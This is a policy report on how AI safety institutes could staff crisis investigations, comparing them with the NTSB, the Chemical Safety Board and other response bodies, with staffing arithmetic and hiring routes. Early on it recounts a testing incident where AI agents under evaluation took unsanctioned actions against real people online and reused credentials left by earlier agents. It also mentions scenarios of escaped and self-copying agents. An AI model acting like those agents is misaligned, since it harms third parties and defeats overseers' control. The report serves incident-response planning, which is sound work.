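The Mythos release and AISI's July testing incident were both milder than the seven scenarios, but they show where the expert work in a crisis comes from. Officials had more than a year of warning that AI was approaching Claude Mythos's level of hacking ability before Anthropic released the model in the spring. Even so, the White House hastily set up a task force in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting, according to IFP.

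Even without a crisis, the model's release meant that at least four parts of government needed expert advice on it at once, including CISA, which lacked access to it for weeks. By early May, AISI had also published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second powerful model evaluators had to examine within weeks.

CISA's problem was lack of access, which more analysts would not have solved. AISI may face the same problem. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not be able to test the two companies' new models.

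AISI's July incident gives a better measure of how long an investigation takes. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AI agents under evaluation had been taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet since 25 July. Staff ended all the test runs within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Over the following hours and days, they used automated scanning and expert reading to review all 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. They found no evidence of real-world harm.

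The rest took much longer. AISI published its account in August, with a 35-page technical report, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume only around the start of October, nine weeks after the alert. Several teams worked on the repairs, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

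On 23 October, 87 days after the alert, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published an explanation of the agents' behaviour in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had not yet completed an outside review.

That investigation has six named authors. If they had all worked on it full time for the 87 days, at 40 hours a week, they would have spent about 3,000 person-hours. The actual figure may be lower, because they probably had other work, or higher, because unnamed colleagues and Anthropic's researchers also contributed.

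The incident also seems to have displaced other work. AISI's blog lists six posts between 7 and 23 July but only two in the next nine weeks, one of which was the incident report. Summer holidays may explain part of the drop.

A crisis investigation could take more or less than three months. AISI could set its own pace because the immediate danger was over within an hour, whereas a government facing continuing harm would push for answers sooner. But AISI also had unusual advantages. It owned the test machines, had records of every run, and could switch everything off. Investigators of an attack on a power company would probably start with less evidence and control.

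The escaped espionage agent is the closest of the seven scenarios to the real incident, although AISI had given its agents internet access and they did not break out of their test environment. The scenario's list of specialists was partly right. It includes multi-agent safety, which was relevant because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

Security engineering was a large part of the work, though it appears in none of the seven lists. Staff also had to notify the software platform GitHub, contact the people affected, work with both developers, and start checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. Planners should add these jobs to any list they take from the scenarios.

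### Covering a post day and night

Suppose somebody must fill one post for all 168 hours of the week. A full-time employee might provide 33 productive hours a week after leave, illness, training and handovers.

People needed = 168 ÷ 33 ≈ 5.1

Each post therefore needs about five people, so five specialist posts need about 25. Staffing even one seat on the hotline that Wasil and colleagues recommend would take five people.

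Twenty-five people would be nearly all the technical staff at the US centre, which has perhaps thirty staff in all, and about a quarter of the technical staff at AISI. AISI could spare that many for some time, but the US centre would have to stop almost everything else.

Longer hours would temporarily reduce the number of people needed. If everyone worked 60 productive hours a week, each post would need about three people, and five posts would need about 14. An institute might do this for the first week, but if it continued, people would tire and make mistakes, and nobody would be left to replace them.

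If each category of specialist fills one round-the-clock post, and each post takes about five people, the stolen-model scenario would need about ten people for its two categories. The power grid and warning system scenarios have six categories each, so each would need about 30 people.

Not every specialist has to work at night, however. In the grid scenario, a planner might staff evaluation and monitoring around the clock, which takes ten people, and have two people work ordinary hours in each of the other four categories. Deciding in advance which posts can close at night would reduce the total by about twelve people, to 18.

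The five people sharing a post must also be able to do the same job, because a biologist can't take over from someone analysing server logs. The four AISI staff whom a reporter watched testing a chatbot on anthrax would be one too few to keep such a post filled. An institute may have plenty of staff overall but too few in the field a crisis needs.

### When cases arrive faster than analysts can finish them

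A rota shows how many people it takes to keep a desk staffed, but whether they can keep up with the work depends on how many cases arrive and how long each one takes. A case might be a power company asking whether its model contains the same backdoor, or a police force asking whether a suspect had help from a chatbot.

Suppose 30 cases arrive each day and each takes eight person-hours, for a total of 240 hours of work a day. Twenty analysts working eight hours each provide 160 hours, enough for 20 cases. The backlog grows by ten cases a day and reaches 140 after two weeks.

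If the analysts took cases in order, a case arriving at the end of those two weeks would wait seven days before anyone looked at it. Someone would therefore have to sort cases as they arrived, so that an urgent warning did not wait behind a routine question. Sorting needs an experienced person, who would then have less time to work on cases.

Ten extra analysts would prevent the backlog if they started on the first day. If they started after two weeks, they would only stop it from growing, and clearing the 140 waiting cases over the next two weeks would take twenty extra analysts rather than ten. Even fast-track federal hiring routinely takes three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and if the ten arrived after three months, 900 cases would be waiting.

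Cutting the time spent on each case works as well as adding people. The original twenty analysts could keep up if each case took five hours and twenty minutes. In AISI's incident, for example, reading all 122 runs by hand at eight hours each would have taken 976 hours, or about six days for twenty analysts. Automated scanning helped staff decide where to look.

The calculation also assumes that 20 analysts are at work every day, including weekends. If each works five days a week, the institute needs 28 of them. With the 25 people covering the five specialist posts, the total is 53, about half of AISI's technical staff and far more than the US centre employs. Some people could do both jobs, but not during the same shift.

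These results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If ten cases arrived a day instead of thirty, ten analysts would be enough. Nobody can know the rate before a crisis, so planners should run the calculation with several rates and decide at what rate they would call for outside help. Once a crisis begins, a few days of real figures will be more useful than the original guess.

### Why headcount overstates the staff available

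An institute can't assign all its staff to a crisis. Some are managers or support staff, and others are ill, on leave or trained in the wrong field. Routine work also continues, because developers keep releasing models that need testing.

Suppose that 15% of technical staff are away, half of the rest have relevant skills, and a third of those must keep essential routine work going. Of 100 technical staff at AISI, about 28 would then be available, just enough to fill five round-the-clock posts, with nobody left to work through cases. The US centre probably has about 26 technical staff, so about seven would be available, enough for one round-the-clock post. These percentages are guesses that an institute should replace with its own figures.

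Confidentiality can further reduce the number of experts able to do the work. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, AISI and Anthropic agreed to let only a few researchers at each organisation read the complete transcripts in the July investigation. A larger group had versions with sensitive details removed. Another dozen experts would not have sped up the work that needed the full text unless both organisations had agreed to let them see it.

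Permanent hiring is too slow to fill the gap during an emergency. By AISI's account at the time, its parent department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and building a technical team of just over thirty took until May 2024. That was quick for a government, but most of the crises in the scenarios would end before hiring at that pace could fill one full rota.

The US government would have trouble finding the experts it already employs. Interviewees told the Institute for Law & AI and its partners that there was no comprehensive database of AI security specialists with clearance, and that agencies often could not see one another's technical skills. An institute can start by listing five of its own staff for each post that must be covered day and night, along with each person's clearance and the work they would have to drop. Anyone listed for two posts can fill only one of them, so the other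 still has a gap.

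## Keeping a standing investigation team ready

An institute could keep a small permanent team to respond to crises. The team would take the first call, secure the evidence and direct the people who join later. If the institute waits for a crisis before choosing its responders, it will spend the first day working out who can drop their other work. The US government has run such teams for decades to investigate transport accidents, chemical explosions and disease outbreaks, and it staffs them quite differently.

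### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country, along with serious accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and ships. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), it had 416 employees in September 2025 and a budget of $145 million for the fiscal year that ended that month. It takes on about 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 abroad. Most cases don't need a team at the site. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 242 domestic launches that year, fewer than one for every five new cases.

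The NTSB sends a "go-team" to major accidents. Rather than forming a separate unit, specialists from across the agency take turns on a duty rota and must be reachable 24 hours a day during their turn. A senior investigator leads the team, and each specialist handles a defined part of the case. In an air crash, one might examine the engines while others reconstruct the weather, the air traffic control or the crew's last few days. The specialists in weather, human performance and survival also work on rail, road and marine accidents. A board member goes along as spokesperson so that the investigators are free to work.

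The go-team is small, and most of the extra expertise comes from the "party system". Each NTSB specialist leads a working group of people from organisations involved in the accident, such as the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* allows for more than 100 technical specialists from as many as a dozen parties.

Under the NTSB's rules, set out in *The Party System*, the board decides whom to invite, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, takes part by law. A party must offer technical expertise and may not send lawyers. Its people report to the NTSB, help to gather facts and check the factual report for accuracy. They take no part in the analysis, though they can submit proposed findings for the public file. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, an older review, judged that this works well in most circumstances despite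 inherent conflicts of interest, but warned that a lack of training and equipment seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead such teams. An AI institute could easily have the same weakness, since a developer's engineers will usually know more about their model than the institute's staff do.

The investigation of the collision between an army helicopter and an airliner over Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows how long each stage takes. Investigators reached the site that night and stayed for about four weeks. *Written Testimony on NTSB Preliminary Report*, by the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, lists eleven parties and nine specialist groups, with a tenth group, for data analysis, added about two months into the investigation. The preliminary report came out after six weeks and gave facts but no cause. The board issued two urgent recommendations to the FAA about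 helicopter routes at the same time, because it thought the danger too great to wait for a full explanation. The final report took a year. The investigation of a door plug lost from an Alaska Airlines flight took about 17 months, and the investigation of the ship that brought down a Baltimore bridge took about 20.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is much closer to CAISI in size. The CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists 42 full-time staff and a budget of $14.4 million. That year companies reported 120 serious chemical incidents to the board, and it sent investigators to six. It published short summaries of many others so that the industry could still learn from them. Its four final reports took 365 to 465 days from the first deployment of investigators.

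Those times are an improvement. In fiscal 2020 the board sent teams to seven new incidents and completed one investigation. By August 2022 it had 12 investigators and 17 open cases, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review of the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Capabilities* (2022). Investigations over the previous five years had averaged 22 months. In the nine months to June 2022, the board sent nobody to a new incident.

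The board struggled to keep its staff. An average of 22% left each year between 2019 and 2021, compared with 7% at the Environmental Protection Agency. When an investigator left, a newcomer had difficulty taking over a half-written report. Managers also kept changing the requirements for reports, and some reports needed another 18 months of revision. In a survey, 14 of the 30 employees who responded named senior leadership as the biggest hindrance to their work. Money was not the main problem, because the board spent only about $10 million of its $12 million budget in fiscal 2021.

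In August 2022, new leaders published a schedule for closing the old cases, and they had cleared the backlog by December 2023. This is the board's own account, but the reports are public, so it is easy to check. The recovery suggests that a small team can complete a lot of work once its managers decide what a finished report looks like.

The board still depends on very few people to approve its reports. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) found that only two of the board's five seats were filled in May. If one of those members left, the other could not approve an investigation report alone. CAISSI, which has only an acting head, should decide in advance who can sign an urgent finding when that person is away.

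| Measure | NTSB | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, September 2025 | 416 | 42 |
| Budget, fiscal 2025 | $145 million | $14.4 million |
| New domestic cases a year | About 1,300 | 120 reported, six investigated |
| Recent time to final report | 12 to 20 months for three major cases | 12 to 15 months |

### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) instead sends out people who are still in training. Since 1951 its Epidemic Intelligence Service has recruited doctors, veterinarians, nurses and scientists for two-year terms, usually several dozen a year. Some work at the CDC and others in state or local health departments. When a health department asks for help with an outbreak, officers travel there, typically for a few weeks, supervised by senior epidemiologists. Between outbreaks they study disease data and do research.

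Officers leave after two years by design, which gradually builds up a pool of trained people elsewhere. Several thousand have been through the programme, and many still work in public health. The CDC can ask former officers to help in an emergency, but those with other jobs can refuse.

AISI might find this model attractive because many of its staff already treat government work as a tour of duty. If it took six fellows a year for two years each, it would have 12 serving at any time, and 24 people would have completed the programme by the end of the fifth year. Former fellows' knowledge of AI systems would go out of date quickly, so they would need refresher training to stay useful. The CSB's experience suggests that a permanent employee should lead each case, because a fellow might leave halfway through a year-long investigation.

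### Choices for an AI institute

A rota is the cheapest way to be ready, but it works best in a large organisation. If an institute wanted six specialists on call at all times, each of AISI's more than 100 technical staff would serve about one week in 17. At CAISSI, which has perhaps 26, each would serve about one week in four, and some specialties might have only one person to call. Unlike night-shift staff, on-call specialists can sleep until the phone rings, but a rota covers only the first hours of a crisis. After that, the institute needs about five people for every post it keeps open around the clock.

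Six dedicated responders would cost about $2.1 million a year at IFP's rate of $350,000 each. That is 21% of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation but about 2.4% of AISI's budget. AISI could afford a dedicated team, but CAISSI would do better with two permanent responders, one to lead investigations and one to manage evidence and logistics, and the other responders serving on a rota.

The permanent members should cover the skills that almost any AI crisis would need: evaluation, safety engineering, log analysis, and computer and network security. Specialists such as virologists or power engineers can join when a case requires them. The NTSB gives each specialist a defined part of the case, and doing the same here would let newcomers know at once whom they worked for. The NTSB also uses a separate spokesperson, which would help too, especially at CAISSI, where several senior officials might call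 the same investigator for updates.

Getting evidence is harder. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence or testify, and companies must report serious chemical releases to the CSB. AISI and CAISI have no power to demand evidence or require incident reports. They could still copy the party system by inviting a developer to supply engineers and records in exchange for the chance to check the facts before publication. This would give companies some reason to cooperate, but a company with something to hide could decline. The institutes' existing agreements with developers could reduce that risk by specifying which logs a company must keep after an incident and how soon it must share them.

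Independence matters because investigators sometimes have to criticise other parts of government. Congress created the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and cut its ties to the department in 1974. The board has no power to regulate, and Homendy (2026) complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that some of its 50 recommendations on the Washington collision were still open six months after the final report. An AI institute faces a similar conflict whenever its own evaluators tested a model before release and missed the fault. In July, AISI had to investigate its own test system.

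A separate agency would avoid this, but it would have to fill every supporting post itself. At one point the CSB's entire IT staff was one person. A separate agency would also lose daily contact with the people who build the tests. A response team inside the institute makes more sense for institutes this small, provided its leader doesn't report to the head of testing. The evaluators who examined the model could then act like parties to an NTSB investigation, supplying and checking facts but leaving the analysis to others.

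### The proposed CAISI+ response directorate

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes something similar on a larger scale. Its "CAISI+" would be an enlarged CAISI, still within the Commerce Department, with separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research. The Federation estimates CAISI+ would need 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million in setup costs, partly for highly secure computing.

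In an emergency, the centre would send rapid assessments and warnings directly to the President and the National Security Council. By law, its director would be their principal adviser on AI risks. The director could contribute to the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. This would partly settle who hears from the centre first, which is unclear today.

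The proposal gives much less detail about how the centre would find out what had happened. It suggests that the White House study whether new powers are needed, including subpoena power like the NTSB's. Meanwhile, the centre would draw up rules for emergency access to models, based on its voluntary agreements with companies. Even with a direct line to the President, a director without access to the developer's logs would have little to report beyond the developer's own account.

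The plan also doesn't specify how many people would work on emergency response, and its staff breakdown (research, security operations, policy and support) has no separate share for them. The Federation suggests that the centre could build its core evaluation work first and expand to full emergency response later, with full capacity taking 18 months or more. That order makes sense for expensive secure facilities, but a response team of two or three people needs no new building and could start writing and rehearsing procedures within weeks.

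### Rare crises and idle experts

The main objection to a standing team is that serious AI crises are rare. Skilled people with nothing to investigate may get bored and leave, particularly when AI companies pay several times as much. Supporters reply that the team can run exercises and investigate small incidents between crises, which would keep its skills current and give other staff practice working with it.

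Neither American board's experience shows whether an idle team would keep its staff, because neither board has been idle. NTSB employees tend to stay so long that about a quarter could retire within a year, according to the NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. But they have accidents to investigate regularly, and no competitor is offering them millions of dollars. The CSB lost staff when it had too much work and poor management. Regular cases may therefore help to keep people, but a badly run team can lose them even when it is busy.

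The reply also creates a risk of its own, since a team full of small cases has no time for a large one. A simple formula shows how quickly this can happen:

Open cases = new cases per year × average length of a case in years

The CSB opened six cases in fiscal 2025, and its reports took about 1.1 years on average. At that rate, it would have between six and seven cases open at a time, though it had eight. If each investigation had still taken 22 months, six new cases a year would have kept 11 open.

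AISI's six-author investigation of its July incident took 87 days, about a quarter of a year. At that pace, a team of six taking four cases a year would have one open almost all the time. If its reports took as long as the CSB's, it would have four or five open at once. Two cases a year would be safer, leaving about half the team's time for exercises and preparation. The institute's director should also be able to suspend small cases as soon as a crisis begins.

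Even a busy team may have trouble keeping its funding. The CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* relayed the President's proposal to give the board no funding, little more than two years after the board had cleared its backlog. This was the sixth such proposal across President Trump's two terms, according to Safety+Health's *‘What does improve safety is people,’ Chemical Safety Board member says*. Congress had not adopted any of them, but in May a House subcommittee approved a cut of more than 41%. A response team within a larger institute would be less exposed to such cuts than a separate agency, though its managers might still move its staff to other work after a quiet year.

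### Where the comparison with air accidents fails

A go-team arrives after the crash is over, so its investigators can spend a year finding the cause and issue an urgent recommendation if other aircraft are at risk. An AI incident may still be going on when the team arrives. An agent could be copying itself or attacking another network while the team reads its logs, so someone has to contain it at the same time. The six weeks the NTSB took to issue its first recommendations after the Washington crash would be far too long.

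Containing an incident can also conflict with finding out what caused it. Shutting down a server may erase what was in its memory, and a developer's hurried changes to a model may make the original behaviour hard to reproduce. One member of the response team should therefore work only on preserving evidence, with the authority to ask for a copy before anyone changes the system. If waiting would put people in danger, containment has to come first.

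The NTSB also gets physical possession of much of its evidence. Its staff can collect wreckage and open flight recorders in their own laboratory. The evidence about an AI model is stored on its developer's servers, and sometimes also on those of a cloud provider and a customer, so investigators may see only what those companies choose to copy for them. But a team that obtains the exact model and complete records can rerun the events many times, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft.

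The party system would also be weaker in an AI investigation. An air crash investigation includes an airline, several manufacturers, unions and a regulator, and each has reason to challenge an account that unfairly blames it. Nearly all the people who understand a closed AI model may work for one company. An institute could invite the cloud provider, the affected customer and an independent evaluator such as METR, but none of them would know the model as well as an engine maker knows its engine. At least one of the institute's own investigators therefore needs to be able to run the tests and read the raw logs without the developer's help.

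## Bringing in outsiders under existing hiring and contract rules

Once its own investigators are fully occupied, an institute has to find people elsewhere. CAISSI could use several legal routes immediately, and AISI has rough equivalents. The fastest routes bring in people who already work for the government. Routes for bringing in people from AI companies are slower or restrict what the newcomers may do, and anyone who needs to see secret material must also wait for a security clearance. An institute can avoid most of this waiting during a crisis only if it signs people up and has them vetted beforehand.

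### Borrowing from other agencies

A "detail" is a temporary loan of a federal employee from one agency to another. Because the person already works for the government, the borrowing agency doesn't need to recruit, and a detail could begin within days if both agencies agree. The borrowing agency normally repays the salary, because Congress provided that money for the lending agency's work. IFP suggests details in which the lending agency keeps paying the salary. These are easier to justify when the work also serves the lending agency, as when the Energy Department sends a grid specialist to help investigate an attack on the grid.

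CAISSI could also pay another agency to do the work. The Economy Act allows this if CAISSI has the money and a private firm could not do the job as conveniently or cheaply. The other agency's specialists would stay at their own desks and use computers they already know, so CAISSI would not have to set them up with new ones. The main obstacle is cost, because CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year.

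Security clearances can delay even a loan of staff between government agencies. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's clearances, but the Institute for Law & AI found that an employee who changes agency can wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept theirs, sometimes even when it is higher than the new job requires. In a cyber crisis, the agencies with the best security staff would also be the least willing to lend them, because they would be busy themselves.

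### Hiring from outside government

Three US hiring routes bypass the usual competition for federal jobs. They differ most in who is eligible and what work those hired may do.

| US route | Who qualifies | Who pays | Main limits | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | Federal employees | Usually the borrowing agency | Lender must agree | Possibly days |
| Economy Act order | Another agency's staff | The agency placing the order | Needs money in hand | Possibly days or weeks |
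| Schedule A, critical need | Almost anyone | The government | 60 days in any 12 months | Days or weeks at best |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | The government, or the home employer if the expert waives pay | No work that regular staff do | Often months |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Negotiable | No supervising of federal staff | Three to six months, sometimes a year |

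Schedule A is a list of job categories that agencies may fill without competitive examination. One category covers any "critical hiring need". Schedule A hiring usually takes weeks or months, but this category has few procedural steps, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency could conceivably use it within days or a couple of weeks. The appointment lasts 30 days, and the agency can extend it once for another 30. AISI's investigation of its July incident took 87 days, so anyone hired this way at the start would have left almost four weeks before the end.

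Other Schedule A categories last longer. University faculty can serve up to 130 working days a year in scientific posts. Agencies can hire technical experts for occasional consultation and keep renewing their appointments as long as they work less than about half time. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal hiring system, can also create a new category without asking Congress. A category for AI emergencies would probably be the quickest legal fix.

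Expert and consultant appointments are open to anybody, including employees of AI companies and the self-employed. Their pay cannot exceed the top of the ordinary federal scale before locality pay, which was about $163,000 a year in 2025. But experts may waive their government pay and keep their normal salary from their employer, so the government might not have to pay them.

These experts and consultants can't do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in during a staff shortage. A surge is more or less a staff shortage by definition. CAISSI's regular employees test models and look for backdoors, so a lawyer could reasonably object to hiring a consultant to do more of the same. A virologist or a power engineer would be easier to defend, since CAISSI has few of either. Agencies have to check each appointment against these limits, and inspectors general sometimes audit the appointments,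 which makes officials cautious. The Federal Trade Commission had only nine unpaid experts in fiscal 2021, up from two.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres lend staff to the government. Borrowed staff face few restrictions on their work and can lead projects, though they cannot formally supervise federal employees. They can stay for two years, with one extension of up to two more. The government and the lender can split the cost however they like, and a charitable foundation can cover the lender's share.

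For-profit companies, including public benefit corporations, cannot take part, which rules out most of the people who build frontier models. Independent researchers cannot take part either. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, probably could. Candidates must have worked for the organisation lending them for at least 90 days.

These staff loans are slow because each one needs a negotiated agreement that lawyers on both sides approve. A nonprofit lending for the first time must also prove that it is eligible, which it cannot do until it has a particular person to send. After that, its certification is permanent, and other agencies may be able to rely on it. An institute could therefore arrange one small loan from each likely lender now to get the paperwork done. This would not guarantee it staff in a crisis, because the lender can end an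 assignment at any time.

An agency can give Special Government Employee status to someone it has already hired, if it expects that person to serve no more than 130 days in a year. The status is sometimes mistaken for a fourth hiring route. Those who hold it can collect an outside salary while the government pays them, and they face somewhat lighter ethics rules. At five days a week, 130 days lasts six months, long enough for most of the crises in the published scenarios.

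### Why it takes months

Even with these shortcuts, hiring routinely takes three to six months. Some of the delay is legal review, but much of it is ordinary administration. Officials have to define the job, find and assess candidates, and process their ethics forms. Former officials and other experts told the Institute for Law & AI that federal hiring teams are often short-staffed, and that many know too little about AI to assess a candidate who has no advanced degree. Issuing building passes, laptops and computer accounts normally takes another few weeks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) lists burdensome hiring and uncompetitive pay among the main barriers to recruiting AI specialists.

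The security clearance usually takes longest. A Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months, and often a year or more. The process is slow because a limited number of investigators must interview each candidate's relatives, friends, neighbours and former colleagues. Past drug use can lead to a refusal at one agency but hardly matter at another. An interim clearance, granted after an initial review of the paperwork, can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that they can do little useful work.

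Non-citizens can't get a clearance, though agencies can sometimes give them limited access to particular information. This excludes much of the field. Non-citizens earned 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022, according to White House figures quoted by the Institute for Law & AI. CAISSI employs only citizens, even for unclassified work, so it may have to reach non-citizens through contracts or by asking another organisation to do the analysis.

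### The British routes

British rules also require open competition by default. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, allows exceptions of up to two years for temporary appointments and inward secondments. Unlike an American loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a secondment can come from a private company. The secondee's employer keeps them on staff and negotiates with the host over who pays. AISI could therefore borrow an engineer from a frontier developer through a route not open to CAISI, subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

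A fixed-term appointment suits people who have no employer to lend them. AISI pays more than normal civil service rates by adding a technical allowance to the basic salary. In its job advertisements, the allowance for the most senior specialists has been larger than the salary. AISI would probably need outside approval to exceed its £145,000 ceiling in an emergency, so it would be worth asking beforehand.

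AISI has also tried to speed up hiring. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, AISI's former senior AI risk adviser, described a pilot of "Class Approvals", which allow quicker recruitment while keeping interviews and oversight. Wallich also thinks that name-blind applications and standard interview panels, which exist for good reasons, make it harder to spot people with very unusual skills. In an emergency, the institute would often want to hire a particular person, which is hard to do when applications hide names.

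Security clearance for newcomers is slow in Britain too. The target for Security Check, the usual level for regular access to secret material, has been 25 days, and the target for Developed Vetting, the highest common level, has been 95 days. The vetting service has at times missed both targets by a wide margin.

Britain does not bar foreigners from security clearance outright, but it generally expects about five years' residence for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Wallich says these requirements can keep experts without a long history in the country from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. A British researcher who has just returned from a decade in California may find it harder to qualify than a French researcher who has lived in London for 12 years.

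### Contracts signed before a crisis

Contracts avoid some of these problems because the institute buys a service from a firm instead of hiring people. The firm's staff keep their jobs, salaries and shares, and most ethics rules for federal employees do not apply to them, but they still need clearances for classified work.

American agencies can skip full competition when there is "unusual and compelling urgency", and a rival's protest will not automatically stop the work. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 allows a direct award for extreme urgency only if the authority could not have foreseen the need. AISI has spent three years warning ministers about AI emergencies, and a competitor could cite those warnings to challenge an award. Both institutes would do better to sign contracts before a crisis.

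The simplest measure is a crisis clause, a sentence or two in an ordinary research or testing contract that lets the institute redirect the work in an emergency. The contractor's staff already have passes and accounts, and perhaps clearances. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that many government contracts, especially in intelligence, already allow such changes. CAISSI and AISI could check which of their current agreements do.

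A multi-vendor framework covers a wider range of work. The institute holds one competition, chooses several firms and agrees terms and prices with all of them. When it needs help, it places an order, known as a call-off contract in Britain and a task order in the United States. An American framework takes several months or more to set up, but each order then takes between a few weeks and two months. That is faster than hiring but still too slow for the first weekend of a crisis. The institute could shorten the wait by drafting likely orders beforehand, leaving only the names, dates and amounts to fill in.

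For the first few days of a crisis, the best arrangement is a "zero-hour" contract with named experts, whom the institute clears and equips in advance and then pays only for the hours they work. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency similarly signs contracts for supplies and services before a disaster and draws on them afterwards. Under a pure zero-hour contract, however, experts earn nothing while they wait, so they have little reason to stay available. A retainer, a regular fee for being on call, gives the institute a better claim on their time.

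Retainers would use up CAISSI's money quickly. If it can spend about $850,000 a year on outside specialists, a $10,000 retainer for each of 30 experts would take $300,000. A first Top Secret clearance costs the sponsoring agency more than $5,000, so clearing all 30 would add a one-time cost of more than $150,000. That would leave at most $400,000, enough to employ fewer than 14 of the 30 for one month at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year. CAISSI needs an emergency fund, or a promise of one from the Commerce Department, before it builds a long list of experts.

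Contractors also need supervision. Under American rules, only government employees may make decisions that commit the government, and contractors may not direct those employees. Contractors may generally diagnose a fault or advise on how to contain it, but the agency must have people who understand the advice well enough to question it. For an institute with about seven staff free in a crisis, the need for supervision could limit the number of contractors before the budget does.

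### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union already keeps private firms on call for cyberattacks. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of incident-response services from companies that meet standards of skill and trustworthiness. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs the reserve and signs the contracts. In August 2025 the European Commission agreed to give ENISA €36 million for the reserve over three years, or about €440,000 a year for each member state.

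Only a national cyber crisis authority or response team, the body that protects the EU's own institutions, or certain associated countries outside the Union can request help from the companies. The incident must be significant or large-scale, and the requester must also be using its own resources to deal with it. ENISA has to answer within 48 hours. If several requests arrive together, it weighs the severity of each incident, the kind of organisation affected and the risk of the damage spreading to other countries.

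An AI institute could copy most of this. The rules set out in advance who may request help, which incidents are serious enough to qualify and whose requests take priority, so that these decisions don't take up the first day of a crisis. The Reserve can also convert unused response hours into preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences. An institute could similarly spend unused prepaid hours on exercises, so that after a quiet year its contractors would know its systems.

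Two features of the Reserve would be harder to reproduce for AI. Many companies regularly provide cyber incident response to banks and manufacturers, so ENISA buys from an existing market. Few firms investigate misbehaving frontier models, and some of the most capable people work for the developers. The Reserve also saves money on the assumption that 27 countries will not all need help at once, but a fault in a widely used AI model could affect all of them at the same time.

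### Several employers calling the same people

An expert can sign standby agreements with CAISSI, AISI and a federal security agency, and each will count that person towards its own capacity. If all three list the same 30 people, their lists add up to 90 experts, but only 30 people are available to share between them in a crisis. American agencies hire separately and do not share this information as they hire, so the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete for the same candidates. New government units also keep appearing. In November the Justice Department set up one to stop people from manipulating AI (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*), and it may well want technical advisers too.

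The developers are now recruiting from the same pool. On 3 December the Super Intelligence Force met the six companies that had signed a White House safety accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each must have an outside auditor and an internal team monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

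If every internal team and every auditor needed five experienced people, the six companies would need 60 people within four weeks, about twice CAISSI's staff. The real effect could be much smaller because the accord is voluntary and has no penalties for missing a date, one audit firm could serve several companies, and some internal teams may consist of people who already do the job. But the auditors will be busiest at the worst time, during an emergency. The developer whose model caused it will want its own engineers and its auditor at work that night, and every other developer will want to know whether its models have the same fault.

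An institute can limit the damage by asking everyone on its list what other commitments they have and which come first. It could also ask developers to include a clause in their audit contracts releasing named staff for government work in a declared emergency. This is easiest to negotiate before the contracts are signed, which gives CAISSI until the end of the month. An auditor paid by the developer under investigation would have to stay off that case but could still help with another company's model.

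### One hire, with and without preparation

Suppose a grid operator discovers a backdoor in its AI model on Monday 6 March 2028. CAISSI wants to bring in an engineer from a frontier developer who has spent years finding such backdoors. She is an American citizen and has never held a security clearance.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't cover her because she works for a company. An expert appointment is also doubtful, since CAISSI's own staff already test for backdoors. That leaves the critical-need route under Schedule A. Everyone hurries, and she applies for a Secret clearance on 13 March and starts work on 20 March. Her laptop and accounts are ready on 10 April, after the normal three weeks or so. Her 60-day appointment ends on 18 May. If the clearance takes four months, it arrives on 13 July, eight weeks after she has gone back to her old job. The government gets five and a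 half weeks of proper work from her, none of it on classified evidence.

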